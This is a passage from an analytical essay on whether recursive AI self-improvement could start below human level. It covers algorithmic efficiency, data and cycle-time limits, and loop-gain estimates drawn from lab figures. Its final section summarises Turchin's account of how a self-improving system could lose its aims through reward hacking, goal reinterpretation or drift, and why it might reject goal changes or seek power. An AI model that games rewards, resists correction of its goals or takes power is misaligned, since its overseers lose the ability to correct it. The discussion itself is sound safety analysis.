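More chips may also be necessary to benefit from better algorithms. An earlier estimate put the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing modern features from a small language model and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to perform as well. Most features improved efficiency less than twofold, and all the features tested improved it less than tenfold together.

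They then compared designs at several sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. Extending the trend to the computing power of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the switch to an early form of Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352. They could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the Transformer and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it trains on.

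If this is right, what looks like steady algorithmic progress is partly growth in computing power. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same further improvement, mixture of experts. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs trained with the same amount of compute grows by about 63% a year without any new discoveries, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

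The 2023 estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. It assumes a training run of about 10^22 calculations, a million times as many as where the fitted trend begins, while the largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the work on training models to reason at length.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what would happen if algorithms improved but training computing power didn't:

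capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training computing power, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing, because the lab can't train a model large enough to use the better algorithms. If T then also rises to 1,000, capability rises to 1,000,000.

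In this case, an explosion of AI research on fixed hardware would stall once A reached T. When the lab got more chips, the unused algorithms would produce a sudden gain. A long chip shortage followed by rapid expansion could therefore lead to more abrupt progress than steady growth in chips would.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that an explosion would stall like this. Labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs, unlike academic groups that can't afford large ones. AI researchers on fixed hardware could also shift their search to such methods, though how much they would find is unknown. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments showed only modest gains at small scale, but those gains came from a field that mostly wasn't looking for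 them.

### Data and a plateau at human level

Bostrom expects AI progress to pass human level without stopping there. Human ability is not an obvious boundary for a machine, so there is no general reason why improvement should become much harder at that point. Training data could make it harder, though, because language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and a system that did this perfectly would produce human-level work.

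A learner can still surpass the people it learns from, because different people know different things and make different mistakes. If 21 doctors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. A model that learned from all of them could do better than any one doctor, though it would keep any mistake that most of them shared.

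A system can also learn from results. Developers can let a model attempt a mathematics or programming problem many times and reward the attempts that pass an automatic check. The check, rather than the ability of the people who wrote the training text, limits what the model can learn. Chess programs far surpassed the best human players because the rules determine who has won.

Much human work produces output that nobody has a clear way to rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that AI performance may level off on such work, and that some skills depend on information people never write down. A nurse, for example, may notice that a patient is getting worse before the chart shows it. Even unlimited efficiency might not give an AI such skills with current designs and training methods. An explosion in efficiency could therefore end with AI still below human level in some areas.

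A plateau caused by limited data would last longest in the abilities that AI research needs least, because the code and many of the experiments in that research can be checked by running them. A few weak areas could therefore keep an AI below human level for years while it became far better at research than any person. Data limits are one of the better reasons to expect AI to stay below human level, but a much weaker reason to expect no intelligence explosion before it gets there.

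Data could still limit research. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If he is right, much of the progress that people credit to better algorithms came from better training data. It seems that a lab can gain only once from removing bad text from a training set. Gundlach and colleagues report a comparison in which a new dataset was claimed to give a tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

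Other data may be easier to produce. AI could design practice tasks with automatic checks, and its users generate more data as they work with it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, so data won't become a bottleneck. These arguments are strongest for software and mathematics. If the missing data come from patients, factories or laboratory experiments, somebody has to collect them, which can go no faster than the real-world processes that produce them. A data shortage in those areas would hold back human developers as much as self-improving AI.

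### The time each cycle takes

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff gave an example of how growth could become infinite. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which adds up to four, so computers would be infinitely fast after four years.

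The example depends on the time between chip generations shrinking towards zero. Suppose instead that designing, making and installing new chips always takes at least six months. Computer speed then doubles after 2, 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 years, and every six months from then on. Computers are 16 times as fast after four years and about 65,000 times as fast after ten. Speed is finite at every date, but it still grows far faster than at the start.

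Larger gains per cycle don't change this. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each yearly cycle adds the square of the current level. Capability reaches 6 after one year, then 42, then 1,806, and about 3.3 million after four years. If the same gains accumulated continuously, as in the earlier example, capability would become infinite in six months. With a fixed cycle, only a finite number of gains can happen by any given date, and each gain is finite, so the total is always finite.

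*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that infinite growth requires capability to keep rising without limit as the cycles continue, and infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time. Cycles of ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year and so on would all fit into one year. But the total time can grow without limit even when each cycle is shorter than the last, as it would with cycles of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year and so on.

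In practice, generation times are unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The paper's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process, to months for a better training method, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest cycles affect only a small part of the system. An agent that kept rewriting the software around its model would probably soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

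The paper therefore considers a different course plausible, in which progress would begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the cycles, and settle into a much faster exponential when they can't get any shorter. It would later level off as AI approaches some limit.

A minimum generation time slows an explosion but doesn't prevent or end it. It also sets a minimum length for the moderately capable stage. If AI needs ten cycles to get from the onset to human level, the stage lasts five years with six-month cycles and ten months with one-month cycles. For the stage to last decades, each cycle would have to take years or achieve very little.

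### One project against the rest of the world

Robin Hanson objects that a single project would have to do more to improve its AI than everybody else does. In his debate with Yudkowsky, he imagines a company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

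Hanson thinks Douglas Engelbart's team came closest to trying it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext to 1,000 computer professionals, years ahead of almost everyone else. But its tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson concludes that a small team usually can't supply the thousands of small insights that useful tools need. He adds that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

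The more effort the outside world puts into improving the system, the later Bostrom's crossover comes. In the earlier example, the system reached the crossover at 100 points of intelligence. If chip makers, universities and other labs add 900 units of useful effort to the engineers' 100, the crossover moves to 1,000 points. If human level is 200 points, the crossover then comes after human level instead of before it.

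However, much of that outside effort may also come from AI. If ten labs use similar systems and learn from one another's results, AI can do most of the research in the field even though no single system does most of the work on its own improvement. A shared explosion depends on the loop gain of the whole field. Hanson's objection is therefore a good reason to expect one project's crossover to come later and a solitary takeover to be unlikely, but a much weaker reason to expect AI in general to stay moderately capable.

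Benthall argues that recalcitrance is high whatever the size of the project. He focuses on prediction because he thinks an AI can't improve its intelligence in any field without improving its predictions there. In his model, the AI starts with beliefs about which explanations are likely and updates them as it receives data. It can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with better beliefs or getting better data. Its calculations can't be more accurate than perfect or faster than the hardware allows, and it has no intelligent way to change its starting beliefs without evidence. Only data has no known limit, and the AI has to interact with the world to get it.

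These limits show that self-improvement must end, but not how soon. A program that runs at 1% of its hardware's maximum speed can still become 100 times as fast. The argument about starting beliefs also depends on where the model's boundaries lie. A neural network's design works much like a set of starting beliefs, because it makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers replaced the LSTM with the Transformer after seeing how both performed, and an AI that runs experiments could likewise change its successor's design based on the results. Benthall's strongest point is that better data and hardware come from outside the system and may get harder to obtain. He says his argument isn't decisive.

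Limits like these could end an explosion at almost any level. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several well short of the limits of intelligence itself, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, and weaknesses inherited from the AI that started the process. An early explosion could stop at such a limit below human level, as in Burtsev's example. People would then have to find a new approach, and how long that took would depend on research that the existing AI might not be able to do.

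### Gains that AI would already have used

Bostrom describes gains that could make progress very fast once a machine reached human level. The machine could read far faster than a person and absorb much of what is on the internet. If it ran on little hardware, its owners could buy much more.

Members of an online reading group on his book objected that developers would not leave such gains unused until then. A system would probably read most of the internet while becoming competent, because that reading would help make it competent. If extra hardware were cheap and useful, its developers would already have bought it. Gains that don't require human-level ability should therefore be mostly used up by the time AI reaches that level.

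Language models developed in much this way. They trained on enormous amounts of text long before they could do most human jobs, and companies spent heavily on chips to get them that far. One reply in the discussion was that a system might be unable to use a resource until some key ability arrived, and then use it all at once. But anyone making this argument would still have to explain why that ability should arrive suddenly and at human level.

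The objection removes one reason to expect a jump at human level, but the gains still come, earlier and more gradually. If extra hardware could produce a tenfold improvement, using it all in one month would look like an explosion. The same improvement spread over the five years before human level would add about 58% a year, which would be hard to tell apart from the rest of AI progress. This fits a crossover that begins early and proceeds one task at a time.

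It also leaves fewer easy gains for an early explosion. If people collect them before the loop gain reaches 1, self-improving AI has to start with the harder ones. A tenfold gain that a lab has already bought with more chips can't later help its AI get through the moderately capable stage.

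## How strong the feedback is in present AI research

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does and how much faster it makes their staff. The figures are rough, and both companies have an interest in how the figures look, but they allow a first empirical estimate of the loop gain.

### What one more ECI point is worth

Cunningham and colleagues restate their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms a lab could measure. Each one-point gain in the AI's ECI score must increase the amount of research the lab gets done by at least 15%.

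The 15% comes from the relation between the ECI and computing power. In Epoch AI's data, a model trained with about 2.7 times as much compute scores 6.5 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Gaining one point therefore requires algorithms to become about 15% more efficient (1 ÷ 6.5, measured in logarithms). With their return to research of 1, a lab that has become 15% more efficient needs 15% more research effort to keep progressing at the same rate. If the better model increases research effort by more than that, progress speeds up. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

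Nobody has measured that gain. As a substitute, Cunningham and colleagues use the uplift that Anthropic's staff report, meaning the factor by which AI raises their output. They start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. Staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Spread evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this gives:

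ln(4) ÷ 16 = 1.39 ÷ 16 = 0.087

So each point has added about 9%, which is below the threshold and gives a loop gain of 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5). The uplift over the same 16 points would have to be nearly twelvefold for a loop gain of 1. The calculation is rough even on its own terms, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model.

### Why the fourfold figure is probably too high

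Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought through the question's subtleties, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

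In METR's own survey, published in May 2026, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Not all of them were AI researchers with access to the newest models, which may partly explain why the two surveys differ. Cunningham and colleagues think the size of such self-reported gains is hard to interpret but the upward trend is clear. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's employees had reported a productivity gain of just 50%.

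People's output is also only one part of research effort, since labs spend heavily on computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's share of research effort is also a third, a fourfold uplift in people's output multiplies total effort by only 1.6 (4 to the power ⅓), or about 3% per point.

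Estimates differ on how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic has estimated that AI would have to speed up researchers' work about fortyfold, roughly ten times the uplift it observed, to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about fivefold would be enough. If overall progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of researchers' work, a fourfold uplift would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

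### Why the value may be rising

The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the later points probably added more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues compare the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped researchers, with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which helped them much more. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold uplift, each of the last eight would have added about 17%, which is above the threshold.

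OpenAI's spending supports the same conclusion. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the agents had become much more valuable to it. But this also means that research effort has probably been growing faster than the threefold a year that Cunningham and colleagues assume. If growth in algorithmic efficiency has not sped up to match, the return to research is below 1, and one ECI point has to be worth more than 15%.

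The table shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. The last column uses a return to research of 2.1, which follows from the highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Assumption about the 16 ECI points | Research effort added per point | Loop gain if return is 1 | Loop gain if return is 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fourfold uplift, labour is a third of effort | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
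| Twofold uplift | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold uplift | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Fourfold uplift, all from the last eight points | 17% | 1.13 | 2.37 |

The lower estimates of the loop gain are more plausible, because they account for exaggerated self-reports or for the computing power that research needs. But the data can't exclude a value above 1, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

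### How much of the work AI does

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out. Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude, so the true share may be higher. Its leaders have put the figure at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, though other programs generated some of that 20%. AI has therefore added a great deal of code that nobody would otherwise have written, and much of it may matter little. Redwood Research argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very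 low value. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a newer index that covers the rest of the research as well. On this index, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that AI "collaborates" at level 3, where it does large chunks of the work under close human direction, and "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By August, more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3, but none had reached level 5.

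Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. A model may be biased when it rates how much models from the same family contribute, and what people write about their work may not match what they did. Still, a change from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be only an error in the ratings.

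The index is somewhat hard to reconcile with the staff poll. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, yet in March the median respondent reported a fourfold uplift. Nearly all of that uplift must have come from tasks that people were directing closely, and they would have had to save about three quarters of their time on those tasks on average. This is possible, since one person can direct several agents at once, but it is another reason to suspect that the fourfold figure is too high.

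A similar calculation for August gives a smaller number. Suppose people save 90% of their time on the 26% of the work that Claude leads, half of their time on the 64% where it collaborates, and none on the remaining 10%. The same research then takes 45% of the human time it used to, so each person gets through about 2.2 times as much. The savings are guesses, but the calculation shows that AI can take part in nearly all of a lab's work without making people even three times as productive.

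### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". The term refers to AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system.

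In mid-August, agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A day an agent spends on a fruitless search counts as much as a day it spends finding an important bug.

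The agents also need a lot of help. OpenAI used another AI system to classify its researchers' tasks by outcome and by how long they would have taken a person. A human intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. They were better at fixing problems with OpenAI's research infrastructure, and one internal team stopped holding help sessions for researchers, partly because attendance had fallen.

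OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. The company cautions that its available computing power grew significantly over the same period. The increase could therefore come from more chips, better agents or both.

The loop gain can also be estimated from OpenAI's spending. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day and salaries are a third of research costs apart from AI agents, those costs come to $6,000 a day per researcher. AI would then account for 9% of the spending on a median researcher and 54% of the spending on one who uses $7,000. Under the earlier rule that 1% better algorithms improve AI as much as 1% to 2% more AI labour, the loop gain would be about 0.1 to 0.2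 if everyone spent like the median researcher, and 0.5 to just over 1 if everyone spent like the heavy user.

This calculation depends on the true cost of a researcher and of AI inside the company, and neither is public. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of the total labs spend on running AI for research. Still, both this calculation and the one from the ECI suggest that the loop gain is probably below 1 and could pass 1 without any new kind of AI, as AI takes a larger share of the work.

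OpenAI's agents supply about 76% of the combined hours (3.1 out of 4.1), so they have already passed the crossover by that measure. They clearly have not passed it when judged by what would happen without people, because no agent decides what the lab should work on. The figures illustrate how AI can do most of the work, measured in hours or lines of code, while its improvements still return too little to sustain an acceleration.

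### Tests of execution and judgement

AI is strongest where someone else has set the goal. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3 times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a speedup of 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean that real training has become 52 times as fast. But at this kind of work, models went from roughly matching a person to far surpassing one in under a year.

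In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic asked teams of agents to find out whether a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored methods on a scale from 0%, where the strong model does only as well as its weak supervisor, to 100%, where it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

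The trial suggests that agents can do more than write code, but its setup favoured them. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents always knew whether a change had helped. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, where it would have mattered most.

Anthropic has also tested models' judgement directly. Its staff took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher's choice sent the work off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

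The test used moments when people had chosen badly, so winning more than half of the comparisons doesn't show that a model is a better researcher than a person. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of those comparisons. At these rates, a model would do better than the researcher overall only if the researcher chose badly in more than two thirds of such decisions. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because each model faced the same moments. However, the judge was also a Claude model, and it may increasingly prefer the suggestions of newer Claude models.

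Anthropic argues that progress will compound even if Claude never acquires good research taste. Most progress in AI is incremental, and if people spend their time setting directions, which is a small part of the work, each of them can steer far more research than before. This is a good argument for a large increase in speed, but by Amdahl's law, the human part would have to keep shrinking for the gains to continue. Anthropic has already met a milder version of this limit, since people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

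Anthropic's formal assessments are more cautious than its essay. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, the company concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. The model also fell short of Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of progress. Like the other figures, this is the developer's judgement of its own product, but it is less likely to be self-serving because crossing the threshold would have been a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy.

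### Whether progress has sped up

If feedback is strong, the capabilities of new models should eventually grow faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete also began growing 40% faster that October. The April change roughly coincides with the rise of models trained to reason at length. It came ten months before Claude Code was released, so coding agents can't have caused it.

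Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI trend. According to the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, it rose linearly by 15 to 16 points a year until Mythos Preview.

Ordinary growth in inputs is enough to explain a rise of this size. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency and cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Together, these would raise the ECI by 16 to 18 points a year:

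6.5 × (ln(3) + ln(4)) = 16.2

6.5 × (ln(3) + ln(5)) = 17.6

The match is only approximate, because there is little public data on training compute since 2024, and researchers infer algorithmic progress partly from how fast capabilities have risen. But the trend includes no large gain that only self-improving AI could explain.

Mythos Preview looked like an exception. According to the forum post, Anthropic's estimate of the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the change begins with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it begins with Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate of the later rate is very unreliable, because it more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, and the higher figure depends almost entirely on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

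*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which summarizes the evidence in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, gives other reasons for doubt. Most of the available tests were too easy for the model, which makes its score less certain. Anthropic accepts that the upward bend was real but attributes it to advances by human researchers, not AI.

The steady trend before Mythos Preview is fairly good evidence that the feedback hadn't been strong for long. If labs kept tripling their other research inputs every year, a lasting loop gain of 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic progress about 2.3 times as fast, because each improvement would lead to another 56% as large, and so on. The ECI would then grow about nine points a year faster. No such increase appeared before Mythos Preview, so either the loop gain was below 0.56 until then, or it had reached that level too recently to have a visible effect,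 or a slowdown in something else had offset it.

The loop gain could have just passed 1 without affecting the trend yet, because a model's score reflects the research that went into building it rather than the help it will give with the next one. Much of the research behind the models of spring 2026 took place in 2025, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's work. If the loop gain passed 1 in the summer of 2026, the first models to benefit might not appear until months later.

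Even then, the effect could be hard to see. Suppose the loop gain is 1.1, direct feedback is 0.4 and the lab's other inputs stay fixed. If efficiency triples in a year, its growth rate rises by about 7%, which adds only half a point a year to the growth of the ECI. By comparison, Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro's score is about seven points wide. Growth in people and chips would increase the acceleration, but would also make it harder to tell how much came from AI.

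### What AI researchers expect

Researchers who work on these systems disagree about whether the gap that humans still fill is temporary or fundamental. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them from August and September 2025, including 11 current or former scientists at leading AI companies and nine academics. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI starts as a coding assistant, takes over research tasks under human direction and eventually runs complete research cycles.

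They disagreed about the last step. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path of incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often thought coming up with them would be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was validation, since a model can easily generate ideas but has trouble telling which are good. One doctoral student thought that even experts with decades of experience struggle with this, and that AI models tend to learn what is typical in their data instead of what is exceptional.

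A scientist at one of the companies argued that there is a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. The scientist expected that past this level, the shortage of human time would no longer limit progress. On this view, a loop gain above 1 depends on one ability, which a system could have well before it matched people at everything else. Anthropic's test of next steps measures something close to this ability, and the models' 20% success rate against strong human choices suggests that they had not fully acquired it by April 2026.

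Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data came up in five. Sixteen interviewees gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth, though only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. One company scientist objected to treating self-improvement as something that will begin suddenly, because it already seemed to be happening gradually.

The interviews are better evidence of which arguments researchers find persuasive than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The first author alone identified the themes, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories. Both sides also had incentives. Companies need to impress investors, and academics told the interviewers that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could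 damage their reputations. The interviews took place before coding agents did most of the coding at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds.

Forecasters in a METR study of August 2025 were cautious. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 8%. By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

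### Whether these systems are below human level

The systems in these studies fall short of human level even within AI research. They need correction on many tasks that take a person half a day, choose worse next steps than a researcher who is working well, and do not fully replace people in any of the work Anthropic measured.

Current AI systems are better than human researchers at some parts of research and worse at others. Mythos Preview can speed up a piece of code far more than a skilled person would in a working day. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged the results. A single score for research ability would be misleading because it would average superhuman optimisation with poor judgement about what to optimise.

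The systems also run in many copies, with about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. So present AI combines both ways in which a system below human level might start an explosion. It surpasses people at part of the research, and its numbers make up for some of its weakness elsewhere.

This supports the first half of the argument for an early explosion. AI that is below human level overall can do a large share of AI research. Bostrom worried that skill at AI design might arrive only with nearly every other human ability. That worry now seems overstated for much of the engineering, though it may still be right for choosing research directions. The second half of the argument, that such AI can raise the loop gain above 1, has much less support. The best available estimates are below 1, and nobody knows how quickly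 they are rising.

### The measurements that would decide

The most useful measurement would be how much more research a lab gets from a small improvement in its AI. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which some researchers use a better model and others a slightly worse one. The trial would have to measure improvements that the lab adopted, because measuring only code or completed tasks would repeat the weaknesses of the existing figures.

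Such a trial would be difficult to run with models that have similar ECI scores. If researchers' output typically varies by about 50% from one person to another, a lab would need roughly 1,000 researchers in each group to reliably tell a gain of 15% from one of 9%. If the models were ten ECI points apart, about a dozen in each group would be enough, because the difference between the two hypotheses would be ten times as large. But the result would then be an average that included old and less useful models, which also makes the 9% hard to interpret. Repeating the ten-point comparison with each new generation of models would at least show whether the value was rising.

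Labs could publish two other sets of figures without running any experiments. One is how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, which affects the return to research. Outsiders have poor data on this for models since 2024. The other is how labs divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, which also affects the loop gain. Anyone could then repeat the calculation from OpenAI's spending without making up the cost of a researcher.

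It would also help to know how much a lab's progress depends on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the answers showed that extra researchers were of little use without extra compute, even a very large uplift from AI would not produce a loop gain above 1 on fixed hardware.

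Most of this information exists only inside the labs. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for their own use. Public benchmarks would then lag further behind the systems doing the research, and outsiders would depend even more on what the companies chose to report. Anthropic has said it will let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures such as its automation index. This would be the first regular outside check on those figures.

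## Whether moderately capable AI systems would stay stable

If self-improvement can amplify itself below human level, moderately capable AI may exist only briefly before something stronger replaces it. Whether that counts as instability depends on what "stable" means. It could mean that a single system keeps its level of ability, that the world's most advanced systems stay at a moderate level, or that a system keeps its aims while people change it, or while it changes itself or helps to build its successor.

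A single system keeps its ability almost automatically. A trained language model is a large file of numbers, and a computer that runs the same file in the same way will do equally well on the same problems next year. A saved copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can still do everything it could do in February 2025, even though Claude Opus 4.8 is far more capable and the older model's knowledge of events is out of date.

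An unchanged model can even become more useful, because developers can give it better tools. Chan and colleagues count better software for tool use among the gains that most estimates of the returns to AI research leave out. A model's behaviour can also depend on its surroundings. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective solutions than single agents did, but less aligned ones. (An aligned system acts as its developers and users intend.)

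An early crossover would leave finished models as capable as before. If the loop gain were also above 1, the crossover would first threaten the stability of the frontier, meaning the level of the most advanced systems. The frontier could then leave the moderate range even if millions of older models kept running.

### How a system could spoil its own aims

A self-improving system's goals are less secure than its abilities, because the goals could change with each new generation. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, argues that dangerous self-improvement could begin before AI reaches human level, in a system that is much better at writing code, or at some other narrow kind of optimization, than at other tasks. He gives EURISKO as an example. He thinks such a system would be extremely dangerous because it couldn't model people or understand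 what they want.

Changing an AI takes engineering skill, but predicting how the change will affect its aims takes an understanding of the AI and the people it is supposed to serve. A system could acquire the skill long before the understanding, and could then make changes whose effects it didn't foresee. For example, it might rebuild an assistant to score higher on a test of customer satisfaction. If the easiest way to raise the score is flattery, the new assistant will flatter customers, and a system that understands code but not people may notice only the better score.

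Turchin describes several ways an AI system's aims could change. A system that receives a reward for good results may find a way to get the reward without the results. It may keep its final goal but change its plans so much that it behaves quite differently. It may also reinterpret the goal, like a robot told to remove all spheres from a room that concludes its owner's head is a sphere. Finally, the goal may drift when a new design has to store it in a different form. The system wouldn't correct that error, because it would judge the error by its new goal.

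Turchin writes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky believe that once self-improvement passes a certain threshold, AI will develop so quickly that its creators can no longer change its goals. If they are right, people have to settle the goals before then. An early explosion would bring this deadline forward, to a time when the AI might be too weak to understand the goals people were trying to give it.

A capable AI would have a reason to protect its goals. If its only goal is to cure malaria, it can predict that a version of itself with some other goal would cure fewer people, so it should reject a change to that goal. The same reasoning would protect a bad goal, which is why the deadline matters. A weaker AI has the same reason to reject such a change but may not notice what it would do. Giving the AI good goals beforehand would then not be enough, since it could lose them by accident.

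However, the deadline depends on how fast AI progresses, and an early explosion might start slowly. In Burtsev's example of weak amplification, progress hardly sped up while the loop gain was above 1. At that pace, developers would have about as much time to correct a system's goals as they have now.

### Caution and testing

A system that can't foresee the effects of a change can still avoid changes that look risky. Turchin uses "evolution" for learning, adding computing power and upgrading separate modules, and "revolution" for replacing the architecture, the goal system or the main algorithm. He expects AI to usually prefer evolution because its results are more predictable, although revolutions produce most of the gains.

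He adapts a simple rule for this choice from earlier work by Carl Shulman. Turchin applies it to an AI that is trying to take power from humanity, but it works for any goal. The system should leave itself alone if:

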